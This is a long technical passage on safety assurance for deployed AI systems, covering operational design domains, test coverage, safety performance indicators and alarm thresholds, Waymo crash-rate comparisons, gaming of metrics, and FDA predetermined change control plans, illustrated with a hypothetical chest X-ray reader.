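The hardest thing to establish about an ODD is that it is complete. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, makes completeness an explicit claim in the safety case. SACE uses the term "operational domain model" for the ODD. The developer must argue that the model includes every element of the surroundings that could affect safe performance, and that it describes each one in enough detail. A validation report provides the evidence that every such element is included.

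A correct list can still be too coarse. An office robot's model might include doors, but a laser sensor may fail to detect a translucent door, so the model also has to include what the doors are made of. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too broad, since children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But with too much detail, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

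Hawkins and colleagues also ask developers to describe operating scenarios, sequences of events inside the domain such as a robot and a person approaching the same corner from opposite sides. Experienced people from different backgrounds review these descriptions, using simulations to help them picture the events. The developer can then compare the scenarios with records from systems already in use to find encounters that no scenario covers. EASA similarly expects specialists to check that the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies are correct and complete.

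Reviewers can find only what they can imagine, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street. A restrictive ODD excludes unlisted values of the attributes it names, such as a fifth scanner model, but it cannot exclude cases by an attribute it does not name. Suppose one of the hypothetical hospitals switches on a setting that smooths its images and blurs away small nodules. Every film would still have a permitted age, view, scanner and referral source, so the system would keep clearing them. This makes the comparison with field records more valuable than another round of expert review. While radiologists are still reading every film during a trial, the group can look for anything the AI's misses have in common.

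### Counting test coverage

Testers can measure how much of a domain their tests reach by dividing each attribute into bands and treating every combination of bands as a cell. The number of cells grows very quickly as attributes are added, because it is the product of the number of bands in each attribute. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives this formula for software tests in general.

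Suppose the group wants to show with 95% confidence that the hypothetical X-ray reader wrongly clears fewer than one film in 1,000. The group would need about 3,000 cleared films without an error, because if the true error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 correct results in a row would be about 5% (0.999 to the power of 3,000). The table shows what happens if the group wants this assurance in every cell.

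| Attribute added | Bands | Cells so far | Cleared films needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 3 | 9,000 |
| Scanner model | 4 | 12 | 36,000 |
| Referral source | 2 | 24 | 72,000 |
| Sex | 2 | 48 | 144,000 |
| Body size | 3 | 144 | 432,000 |
| Image sharpness | 3 | 432 | 1,296,000 |

At 4,000 cleared films a month, filling the cells for the first four attributes would take three years, and filling them for all six would take 27. These figures assume that patients are spread evenly over the cells, which they are not, so the actual times would be longer. *SCALOFT* (Proma et al., 2025) reports the same problem for a drone used in underground mines, whose domain model includes airflow, dust, light, methane and wall material. It found that simulating every combination is often infeasible and that testers have to select which ones to run.

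Software testers often choose tests so that every pair of parameter values appears in at least one of them. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a software failure typically involves only one or two parameters, and generally fewer than six. A small set of tests that includes every pair should therefore expose most faults. In one of the paper's examples, 9 of 34 valid combinations are enough to include every pair. For the six X-ray attributes, 12 of the 432 combinations would be enough, and 3,000 films for each of the 12 would take nine months.

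The evidence for that saving comes from software in general. But a neural network combines all its inputs, so it could have a weakness that appears only in large, elderly patients on one scanner, and a test of pairs could miss it. A sensible compromise is to test all pairs, then add any larger combinations that radiologists consider risky.

If the domain is too wide, most cells stay empty and the claim goes beyond the evidence. University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles advises developers who cannot demonstrate safety within their stated conditions to consider restricting those conditions further. But a domain can also be too narrow to be useful. If the hypothetical group dropped two scanners and everyone over 65, perhaps 1,500 films a month would remain, and the radiologists' time saved might not cover the cost of running the system.

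Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing a domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple safety guard, as an alternative to excluding the difficult conditions. In traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking, while on a motorway a camera that sees further ahead could limit the speed. The X-ray group could do something similar by requiring the AI to be more certain before it clears an older patient's film.

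### Deriving the domain from data

A developer can derive the boundary of a system's operating conditions from data, rather than having experts set the boundary and then looking for data to cover it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, published in January 2026 by Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a way to do this for older systems and complex environments that nobody has fully described.

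Each recorded operating condition becomes a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The method places a smooth bump over every point, with a height of 1 at the centre that falls toward 0 with distance. Bumps are wider where points crowd together and narrower where a point stands alone. To score a new condition *x*, the method combines the heights *α*ᵢ(*x*) of all the bumps there:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

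For example, two neighbouring points that each contribute 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The developer decides what share of genuine operating conditions the method may wrongly exclude, say 10%, and the method sets the threshold using recorded conditions held back for this purpose. If the developer has examples of forbidden conditions, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until all of them score below a fixed limit.

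Christensen and colleagues tested this on two experimental systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by vertical and the other by horizontal manoeuvres. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Since they already knew the true domains, they could check the derived ones against a million sample conditions. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the true domain, compared with 79% and 74% if it had accepted every condition. But at the 10% setting, the method recognised only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one's, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either domain.

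The new method was much better than the simplest alternative, the convex hull, which amounts to stretching a rubber sheet around all the points. In another test on the vertical system, the researchers removed the data from one region and declared it forbidden. The hull still accepted 55% of the test points there. The new method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once it had the region's points as forbidden examples. This difference matters when a domain has a hole in it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector whose training data restrict it to patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. Checking only the youngest and oldest ages would wrongly accept a 55-year-old.

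The method has serious limits, most of which its inventors acknowledge. It finds where data are dense, not where the system is safe, so it includes a dangerous condition in the domain if that condition occurs often in the records. In a sparse test with five parameters, the boundary at a fixed threshold depended heavily on one setting. Nobody has tested how well the method works with mislabelled examples or when conditions change between development and use. It also cannot discover a parameter that nobody recorded. Christensen and colleagues present the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case and as a supplement to expert judgement, and the low recognition rates support that modest view. The hypothetical hospital group could best use the method to find gaps in the past films that the experts' table had overlooked.

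### Noticing the edge and falling back

An operating limit improves safety only if the system can detect when it has crossed it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this detection also needs assurance, which offsets some of the benefit of narrowing the domain. ISO expects a vehicle to compare current conditions with its ODD and to predict an exit early enough to act. The vehicle may then switch to its fallback or continue with reduced operation, for example at a lower speed. The standard does not set monitoring requirements for individual attributes, so the developer has to determine them.

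Often no sensor measures an operating limit directly, so the developer needs a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that has a maximum rainfall in its operating domain but no rain gauge. The car uses its automatic wiper sensor instead and treats the switch to fast wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. Not every proxy errs on the safe side. Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, give "daytime (10 am to 2 pm)" as an example of an operating constraint. A clock can enforce this constraint, but it cannot detect when a storm makes it dark at noon.

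Sensors are also noisy and slow, so a careful developer builds in a margin. A drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. Near a boundary, the system may also cross back and forth repeatedly. An autonomous ship in a channel of varying width could keep handing control to its crew and taking it back, so it is safer for such a system to treat itself as outside the boundary for a minimum period. SACE requires developers to examine what happens when the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each situation, they ask whether the system could recognise the boundary too early or too late, misidentify it, or keep its conclusion for too long or too short a time.

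The X-ray reader has an easier task, because each film arrives separately and most of the attributes come with it. Its weak points are the labels and the exclusions, since a radiographer may select the wrong view on the console and a request form may not mention a pacemaker. The second program in the hypothetical table is meant to catch such errors, but if it is a neural network, it needs its own tests and limits. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison because a learned detector would require another ODD.

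Falling back on a person is hard when time is short. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, and they lose skills they seldom use. A chest film can usually wait, and the radiologist reads it from the start instead of taking over halfway, but the hospital needs enough radiologists. If the manufacturer updates the software on model A overnight, every film from that scanner falls outside the domain the next morning and a radiologist has to read it.

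Tests should therefore extend beyond the boundary. ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its edge and outside it, including attempts to switch the system on where it should stay off. The hypothetical group could submit X-rays of children, side views, images from an unlisted scanner and a few knee X-rays, and confirm that every one reaches a radiologist.

### Gradual widening in use

Even a well-drawn domain can widen in practice without anyone deciding that it should. A short-staffed emergency department might start booking its patients through the outpatient clinic, so that much sicker people arrive under a permitted referral source. A technician might register a new scanner under an old model's name because the system otherwise rejects its films. Each change looks like a sensible local fix, and neither changes the text of the ODD.

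Software checks are harder to bypass than written instructions, but they would not catch either of these examples. The group also needs to count the films it admits and rejects by age, scanner and source, and to investigate sudden changes, such as a clinic that doubles its referrals in a month. Drift statistics can detect slower changes in the patients or images. Developers may widen the domain on purpose, and ISO expects them to add conditions step by step, but every new row or range in the table extends the claim that the authority approved and needs its own test evidence. This approach assumes a task with natural limits, such as reading chest X-rays, so it does not suit a general-purpose chatbot.

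## Choosing performance indicators and setting thresholds

The operational design domain limits which films the hypothetical X-ray reader may clear. Even within those limits, the reader could get worse, or may never have been as good as its tests suggested. To detect either problem, the hospital group needs safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the assurance case. The group uses it to check whether that claim still holds while the reader is in service.

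### What turns a number into an indicator

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, makes these indicators mandatory. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) quotes the standard's definition, under which an indicator compares a measured value with a threshold "to condition a claim in a safety case". Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, and his colleague Aaron Kane had worked out the same definition, which they explain in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). The metric must be measured, not calculated theoretically. Comparing it with the threshold must give a result of true or false. The result supports the claim while it is true, and the claim has failed once it turns false.

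Any other number is a key performance indicator, which may be useful but does not belong in the safety argument. Koopman and Kane's example is how smoothly a car takes corners. For the hypothetical hospital group, it might be the hours between taking a film and issuing the report. An error rate alone does not qualify either, because whether a camera that overlooks 1% of pedestrians is adequate can depend on whether the car's other sensors would detect them.

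A single bad event does not always refute a claim. If a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, an incident may be the one allowed or the first of many, and only the history of the whole fleet can show which. Similarly, the hypothetical group's main claim, that the AI misses at most one critical finding per 1,000 films it clears, allows four misses a month. By contrast, a single cleared X-ray of a child would refute a claim that the system never clears one.

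RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends that an indicator have a causal link with the risk and suggests attaching a concrete action to each indicator. The applicant has an interest in a lenient threshold. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British research company TRL, describes a scheme for automated vehicles in which the operator collects the data but regulators are responsible for the targets and thresholds, after consulting the manufacturer. The UN's guidance on driverless vehicles may offer less help with these choices. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to refer manufacturers to five existing documents on driving metrics and data.

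### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries or missed diagnoses, while leading indicators count things that tend to come before harm, such as near misses, hard braking or inputs from outside the system's domain. Lagging indicators measure harm directly, but the data arrive late and, if the system is fairly safe, include few cases. Leading indicators provide plenty of early data, but the data are useful only if the indicator is actually linked to harm. For example, a car may brake hard because its software noticed a pedestrian late or because another driver cut in. A company that tuned its cars to brake more gently would improve the indicator, but its cars might hit more people.

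For the hypothetical X-ray reader, the group might choose these:

| Claim in the hypothetical case | Indicator | Threshold for an alarm | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI clears no film outside its domain | Cleared films that a later check of the records finds outside the limits | 1 | Leading |
| The films still resemble those in the tests | Share of films inside the domain that the AI clears | Below 55% or above 59% in a month | Leading |
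| The AI misses at most 1 critical finding per 1,000 cleared films | Misses that radiologists find when they re-read 400 cleared films | 2 in a month | Between the two |
| The same | Patients whose disease came to light within a year and was visible on the cleared film | More than 48 for a year's 48,000 cleared films | Lagging |

Re-reading falls between the two kinds because a radiologist who finds a missed tumour within days can recall the patient before the delay does much harm.

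### How much a clean record proves

The requirement of 3,000 faultless films for each cell of the hypothetical X-ray domain is an application of what statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose a system fails with the same small probability *p* on every trial, independently of the other trials. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*, which is close to *e* to the power of −*pn* and equals 5% when *pn* is about 3. The true failure rate may be far lower. The bound means only that any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

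*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, examined how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles, a figure from the report quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same cars would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so an estimate that precise needs about 96 deaths and therefore many more miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence, at least for deaths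 and injuries.

Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, argues that the report should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By the site's figures, this correction would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million. More seriously, the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the world changes. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update could invalidate the experience gained before it, and updates may come weekly.

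The hypothetical claim about X-rays is much easier to test. It allows one miss per 1,000 films, so 3,000 films without a miss would be enough. Few tests come out perfect, so the group might plan for a few misses. It would then calculate the bound from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| Misses in the test | Upper bound on the expected number of misses | Cleared films needed to support the claim |
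|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7,750 |

A good system is more likely to pass a larger test. An AI that missed one film in 5,000, five times better than the claim, would have a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 films without a miss and an 87% chance of getting through 6,300 with at most two. But the group has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it stopped at 3,000 films when there were no misses and otherwise continued to 6,300, an AI that fell just short of the claim would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

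### An alarm for the hypothetical X-ray reader

Suppose that after approval, software picks 400 of the 4,000 cleared films at random each month and radiologists re-read them. At the claimed miss rate of 0.1%, they would find an average of 0.4 misses a month. If the rate rose to 0.5%, they would find an average of two. With an average of *m*, the chance of two or more misses in a month is 1 − *e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*). For three or more, the term in brackets becomes (1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

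| | Alarm at two misses | Alarm at three misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm each month, at the claimed 0.1% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Average time between false alarms | 16 months | 10.5 years |
| Chance of an alarm each month if the rate is 0.5% | 59% | 32% |
| Average time until that alarm | 1.7 months | 3.1 months |
| Films wrongly cleared in that time, at 20 a month | 34 | 62 |

A threshold of two misses is better if the first response to an alarm is mild, such as re-reading more films. A false alarm every 16 months would take up some of the radiologists' time, whereas waiting for a third miss would let through about 28 more films showing critical disease. If every alarm shut the system down, the group might reasonably prefer a threshold of three.

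Both alarms are poor at detecting a modest decline in performance. If the miss rate doubled to 0.2%, the two-miss alarm would go off in only 19% of months and the three-miss alarm in 5%. A month without misses is also weak evidence that the claimed rate holds. By the rule of three, 400 films without a miss are compatible with a rate of up to 0.75%, more than seven times the claimed rate.

Counting misses over a quarter instead of a month would reduce false alarms and make detection slightly more likely. Radiologists would re-read 1,200 films in a quarter. An alarm set at five misses would give a false alarm in 0.8% of quarters and would have a 71% chance per quarter of detecting a miss rate of 0.5%. Over the same three months, the monthly alarm set at three misses would have a 2.4% chance of a false alarm and a 69% chance of detection. The group could use a monthly alarm for sudden failures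 and a quarterly one for slow decline.

All these figures assume that the software picks films at random, that misses occur independently and at a steady rate, and that the radiologists who re-read the films find every miss. The last assumption is certainly false. If they found 80% of the misses, the chance of detecting a miss rate of 0.5% in a month would fall from 59% to 48% for the two-miss alarm and from 32% to 22% for the three-miss alarm. False alarms would become rarer too, so careless re-reading would make the system look safer. The group could check for this by secretly adding films with known disease to the pile.

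### Averages that hide a failing group

Suppose 90% of the cleared films come from scanner models A, B and C, where the AI misses 0.05% of them, and 10% come from model D, where it misses 0.5%. The overall rate is 0.095%, so the claim holds, even though patients scanned on model D face ten times the risk of the others. The monthly sample would include only about 40 films from model D, and one of them would be a miss about once every five months.

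The group could re-read all 400 of the model D films each month, which would give the same 59% chance of two or more misses as before. It would also need a separate claim about model D for the indicator to refute. Monitoring many patient groups separately produces more false alarms, however. If the group ran 12 such monitors, each with a 6% monthly chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm in about half of all months. The group would have to raise the thresholds or restrict the separate monitors to patient groups that radiologists have reason to worry about. Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* discusses the ethical side of this problem and argues against judging a system by its net effect alone.

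### Detecting drift

Re-reading requires someone to establish what each film shows. Drift statistics avoid this by comparing current inputs or outputs with those from the tests. The hypothetical AI normally clears 4,000 of the 7,000 films inside its domain each month, or 57%. If the films are independent, the monthly share would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.57 × 0.43 / 7,000). A rise to 60% would be nearly five standard deviations, and the group would notice it at the end of the month without re-reading any films. This is one way to detect that a hospital has switched on a smoothing filter, because the filter would blur away small nodules and the AI would probably clear more of that hospital's films.

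A drift alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may not put patients at risk. A bad influenza season, for example, would lower the share of films that the AI clears even if the system had no fault. Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same, for example if a new disease produces signs that the AI has learned to treat as harmless. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) notes that a model can decline in this way without obvious failure, while the usual computer measurements, such as memory use, stay normal. The paper reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and govern machine learning, and finds many designs and prototypes but fewer trials in realistic or long-term use. Until there is better evidence, the group should use drift alarms mainly to decide which films to re-read.

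### Waymo's crash record and its human benchmark

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes unusually detailed figures on its safety in service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
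|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, because the 95% upper bound for three events is 7.75.

The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They could not adjust for time of day with the available data, although late-night driving is riskier.

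Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, checked the comparison by a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Their injury-crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure.

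The overall reduction was 68%, but results varied widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but injury crashes are a narrower category and the benchmarks also differ. Teoh and colleagues used the human crash rate for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the places where its cars drive, which tend to be denser and more dangerous.

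The main criticism of Waymo's benchmark is that it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Including them is appropriate for estimating how Waymo changes present safety, but a law that requires the standard of a careful and competent driver sets a higher bar. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers cannot easily calculate a crash rate for them. They have tried a stricter benchmark based on insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. The newer cars' safety features therefore explain little of the gap, though this comparison still includes drunk drivers.

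Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's existing for-hire cars and reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says that finding is wrong. Waymo's own count of such crashes is about three, so the comparison depends heavily on how each side defines a serious injury.

Empty cars also distort comparisons of crash severity, because they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless vehicles in reported crashes had nobody inside, and attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human-driven vehicles to this. Empty cars do reduce injuries, but that reduction is not evidence of better driving.

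Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects it to take years to learn the net effect on safety at scale. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* concedes that outside analysis would be more credible but notes that the data are public. The IIHS study has since supplied some of that analysis, and its agreement on injuries makes it hard to dismiss the result for the cities and years it covers. The result does not extend to other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage, or to places unlike the pre-mapped urban roads that Quartz (2026) mentions. Waymo relies on the safety case, made before each release, rather than on this comparison to judge whether its system is safe enough, and uses the crash record to check the case afterwards.

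### Late, missing and gamed data

A missed tumour may take a year or more to come to light, whereas a car crash is obvious at once. If a patient of the hypothetical hospital group learned of a missed cancer after 14 months, the AI would have cleared another 56,000 films in the meantime. Re-reading films can identify suspected misses sooner, but it relies on a reader's opinion rather than a confirmed diagnosis. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe this as a general weakness of safety cases for AI, which often have to rely on expert consensus or comparison with an existing system that was never certified. To check the re-reading, the group could follow a sample of patients through later scans and cancer registries and count how many of the confirmed misses its re-readers had caught.

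Follow-up also undercounts missed diagnoses. A patient with a normal report is less likely to have another scan, may go to a different hospital, or may die without anyone looking at the old film again. A low count could therefore mean that the AI makes few errors or that nobody told the group about them.

Road crash data have similar gaps, and companies write the reports on their own vehicles. Jang found that the written account omitted the injury in at least 7.5% of crashes where the company had recorded one elsewhere in the same report, and omitted the airbag in at least 17.9% of crashes with a recorded deployment. Even an apparently objective indicator, such as the number of vehicles towed, can measure the wrong thing. Companies tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even after a minor bump, so the number partly reflects how they manage their fleets. In Jang's data, a tow truck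 removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. Definitions also change. The federal government raised its threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025, so a later fall in reported crashes may have nothing to do with safety.

Once approval depends on an indicator, people have a reason to improve the number without improving the system. California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a person or the system ended automated driving. A company could lower its rate by choosing easier roads, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against using such records to rank companies. The hypothetical hospital group could lower its miss rate by sending the AI a thousand extra films a month from healthy job applicants. Four misses in 5,000 cleared films is a rate of 0.08%, but the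 AI would be no better and the same four patients would go home with a normal report. Staff who had already found one miss that month might also decide not to count the next as critical.

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators state in advance what they are measuring, in which population, how they will collect the data and what they will compare the result with. For the hypothetical X-ray reader, the case could list the critical findings by name and have software choose the films for re-reading. A panel that does not know the month's count could rule on doubtful misses. The approving authority should receive the number of films and misses for each scanner and referral source, as well as the overall rate, so that it can easily see a sudden influx of healthy job applicants.

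## Planning retraining, updates and rollback

An alarm protects patients only if somebody has to act on it. A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to act. Before the hypothetical X-ray reader goes into service, the hospital group has to decide what its staff must do in response to each alarm. The supplier has to decide how to change the reader later without seeking new approval each time. Both decisions belong in the assurance case, because the authority is approving a system that will change and will probably go wrong at some point.

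### Graded responses to an alarm

The group can investigate while the system keeps running, restrict its operational design domain (ODD), hand the work back to people, roll back to an earlier approved version, or withdraw the system. Some of these responses require staff to diagnose the problem first. A rollback makes sense only if the new version caused the problem, and a restriction works only if staff can tell which films are affected. But staff can send every film to a radiologist immediately and look for the cause afterwards.

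A hypothetical plan for the X-ray reader might look like this:

| Response | Trigger | Time limit | Who can order it | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Two misses among the month's 400 re-read films, or a share of cleared films outside 55% to 59% | Start the next working day, finish in ten | Lead radiologist for the system | Retrieve all films and records for one scanner |
| Restrict the domain | Misses or drift confined to one scanner, clinic or patient group | Same day | Lead radiologist | Remove a scanner from the permitted list and check where its films go |
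| Fall back to people | Three misses in a month, one film cleared outside the domain, or no cause found in ten days | One hour | Any duty radiologist | Switch off automatic clearing for a day |
| Roll back | Tests show that the new version is at fault and the old one still works on current films | One day after the result | Head of radiology, with the supplier | Restore the old version on a spare server and run a day's films through it |
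| Withdraw | No version passes its tests within six months | One week | Medical director or approving authority | Practise notifying patients and referring doctors |

The thresholds follow from the alarm statistics, so the most frequent false alarms lead only to an investigation. The time limits matter because, at a miss rate of 0.5%, about five more patients wrongly receive a normal report in each week spent waiting for a committee to meet.

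Somebody must also have the authority to stop the system, which organisations can easily neglect. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined what leading AI developers publish about their safety arrangements and found a named authority for expanding a system's deployment but none for scaling it back. The developers may have assigned this authority internally, but outsiders cannot check.

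Rehearsing a fallback can show that it would not work in practice. Radiologists in the hypothetical group normally read 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly films, and a full fallback would give them all 10,000. If they can read only 8,000, the backlog will grow by 2,000 films a month, and some of those films will show disease. The group would need a contract with outside readers, or a rule about which films to read first.

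All this should be ready on the first day. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States, 60 of which had a total of 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The group also cannot rely on a regulator to notice a slow decline. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI, the US database of adverse events cannot capture gradual degradation because it is not a reportable event.

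### The FDA's change plans

A pre-agreed change plan states which changes the manufacturer may make without a new approval and how it will test each one. The FDA has the most developed version, the predetermined change control plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve such plans. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer need not resubmit the device for a change that follows the plan, provided that the device remains safe and effective.

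The FDA describes what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* reports that the current version dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

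The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include:

- better performance after retraining on new data of the same kind;
- new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner;
- better performance for a group of patients within the approved use, once the manufacturer has enough data on them.

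The manufacturer must also say how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every site will receive the same version. Local versions can suit local patients better, but each needs its own evidence. If the supplier of the hypothetical X-ray reader tuned a version for each hospital, the smallest hospital might take years to provide 3,000 cleared films for a test.

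The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components, shown here with hypothetical entries for a yearly retraining of the X-ray reader:

| Component | What the manufacturer must settle | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How to collect new data, establish the right answers and keep test data away from developers | Films from every hospital, with answers from a panel of radiologists; developers have no access to the test films |
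| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | The weights but not the network's structure; once a year, or after a confirmed fall in performance |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance | At most two misses in 6,300 cleared films, and no worse than the original or the current version |
| Update procedures | How to install the update, inform users and monitor the results | Two weeks of running unseen beside the current version, then release to one hospital at a time |

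The need for fresh test data is likely to limit how often the supplier can retrain. FDA asks what will stop developers from learning about the test data through repeated use, and the safest answer is a new test set for each update. A set of 6,300 cleared films would take the hypothetical group nearly seven weeks to collect, and the panel would have to read every one. Monthly retraining with a new set each time would therefore be impossible. FDA also asks whether the panel's errors are independent of the AI's, because shared errors would make the AI look better than it is.

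Comparing each update with both the previous version and the original prevents a gradual decline in performance. If the test allowed the miss rate to rise by up to 0.02 percentage points with each update, five updates could double a miss rate of 0.1% without any of them failing. Comparison with the original would reveal the decline.

If an update fails its test, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and withholding the update. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. But a supplier that keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually get a pass by chance. A model just short of the standard has about a 5% chance of passing the hypothetical test, so if the supplier tested ten such models, each on new films, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026)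 proposes that developers state in advance how often their training recipe produces a model that fails. FDA does not explicitly ask for that figure, but having it would help a reviewer judge a pass.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks. The manufacturer compares a version of the device with each change alone to the unmodified device, explains how the planned tests control the risks, and then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, retraining might make the hypothetical reader more willing to clear films while a new scanner produces smoother images.

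### What falls outside a plan

A plan cannot cover a change to a device's intended use, and FDA expects that most changes to the patients or conditions a device is indicated for will need a new submission. In one FDA example, a device checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves urgent films up the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and extend it to new X-ray machines. The manufacturer may not add a function that detects a collapsed lung, even one that is just as accurate, because the plan did not mention it. The supplier of the hypothetical X-ray reader could likewise plan for a fifth scanner model, but it would need a new approval for the reader to clear films of children.

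A listed change also needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, for instance by using a different method to establish the right answers. FDA can treat a device changed this way as adulterated and misbranded, which may lead to seizure or a court order. Changes to the plan itself generally need review too. FDA will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, but it advises manufacturers to set limits on those updates and discuss them with the agency first. According to *AEGIS*, devices on the market are generally locked, and manufacturers change them only through controlled updates.

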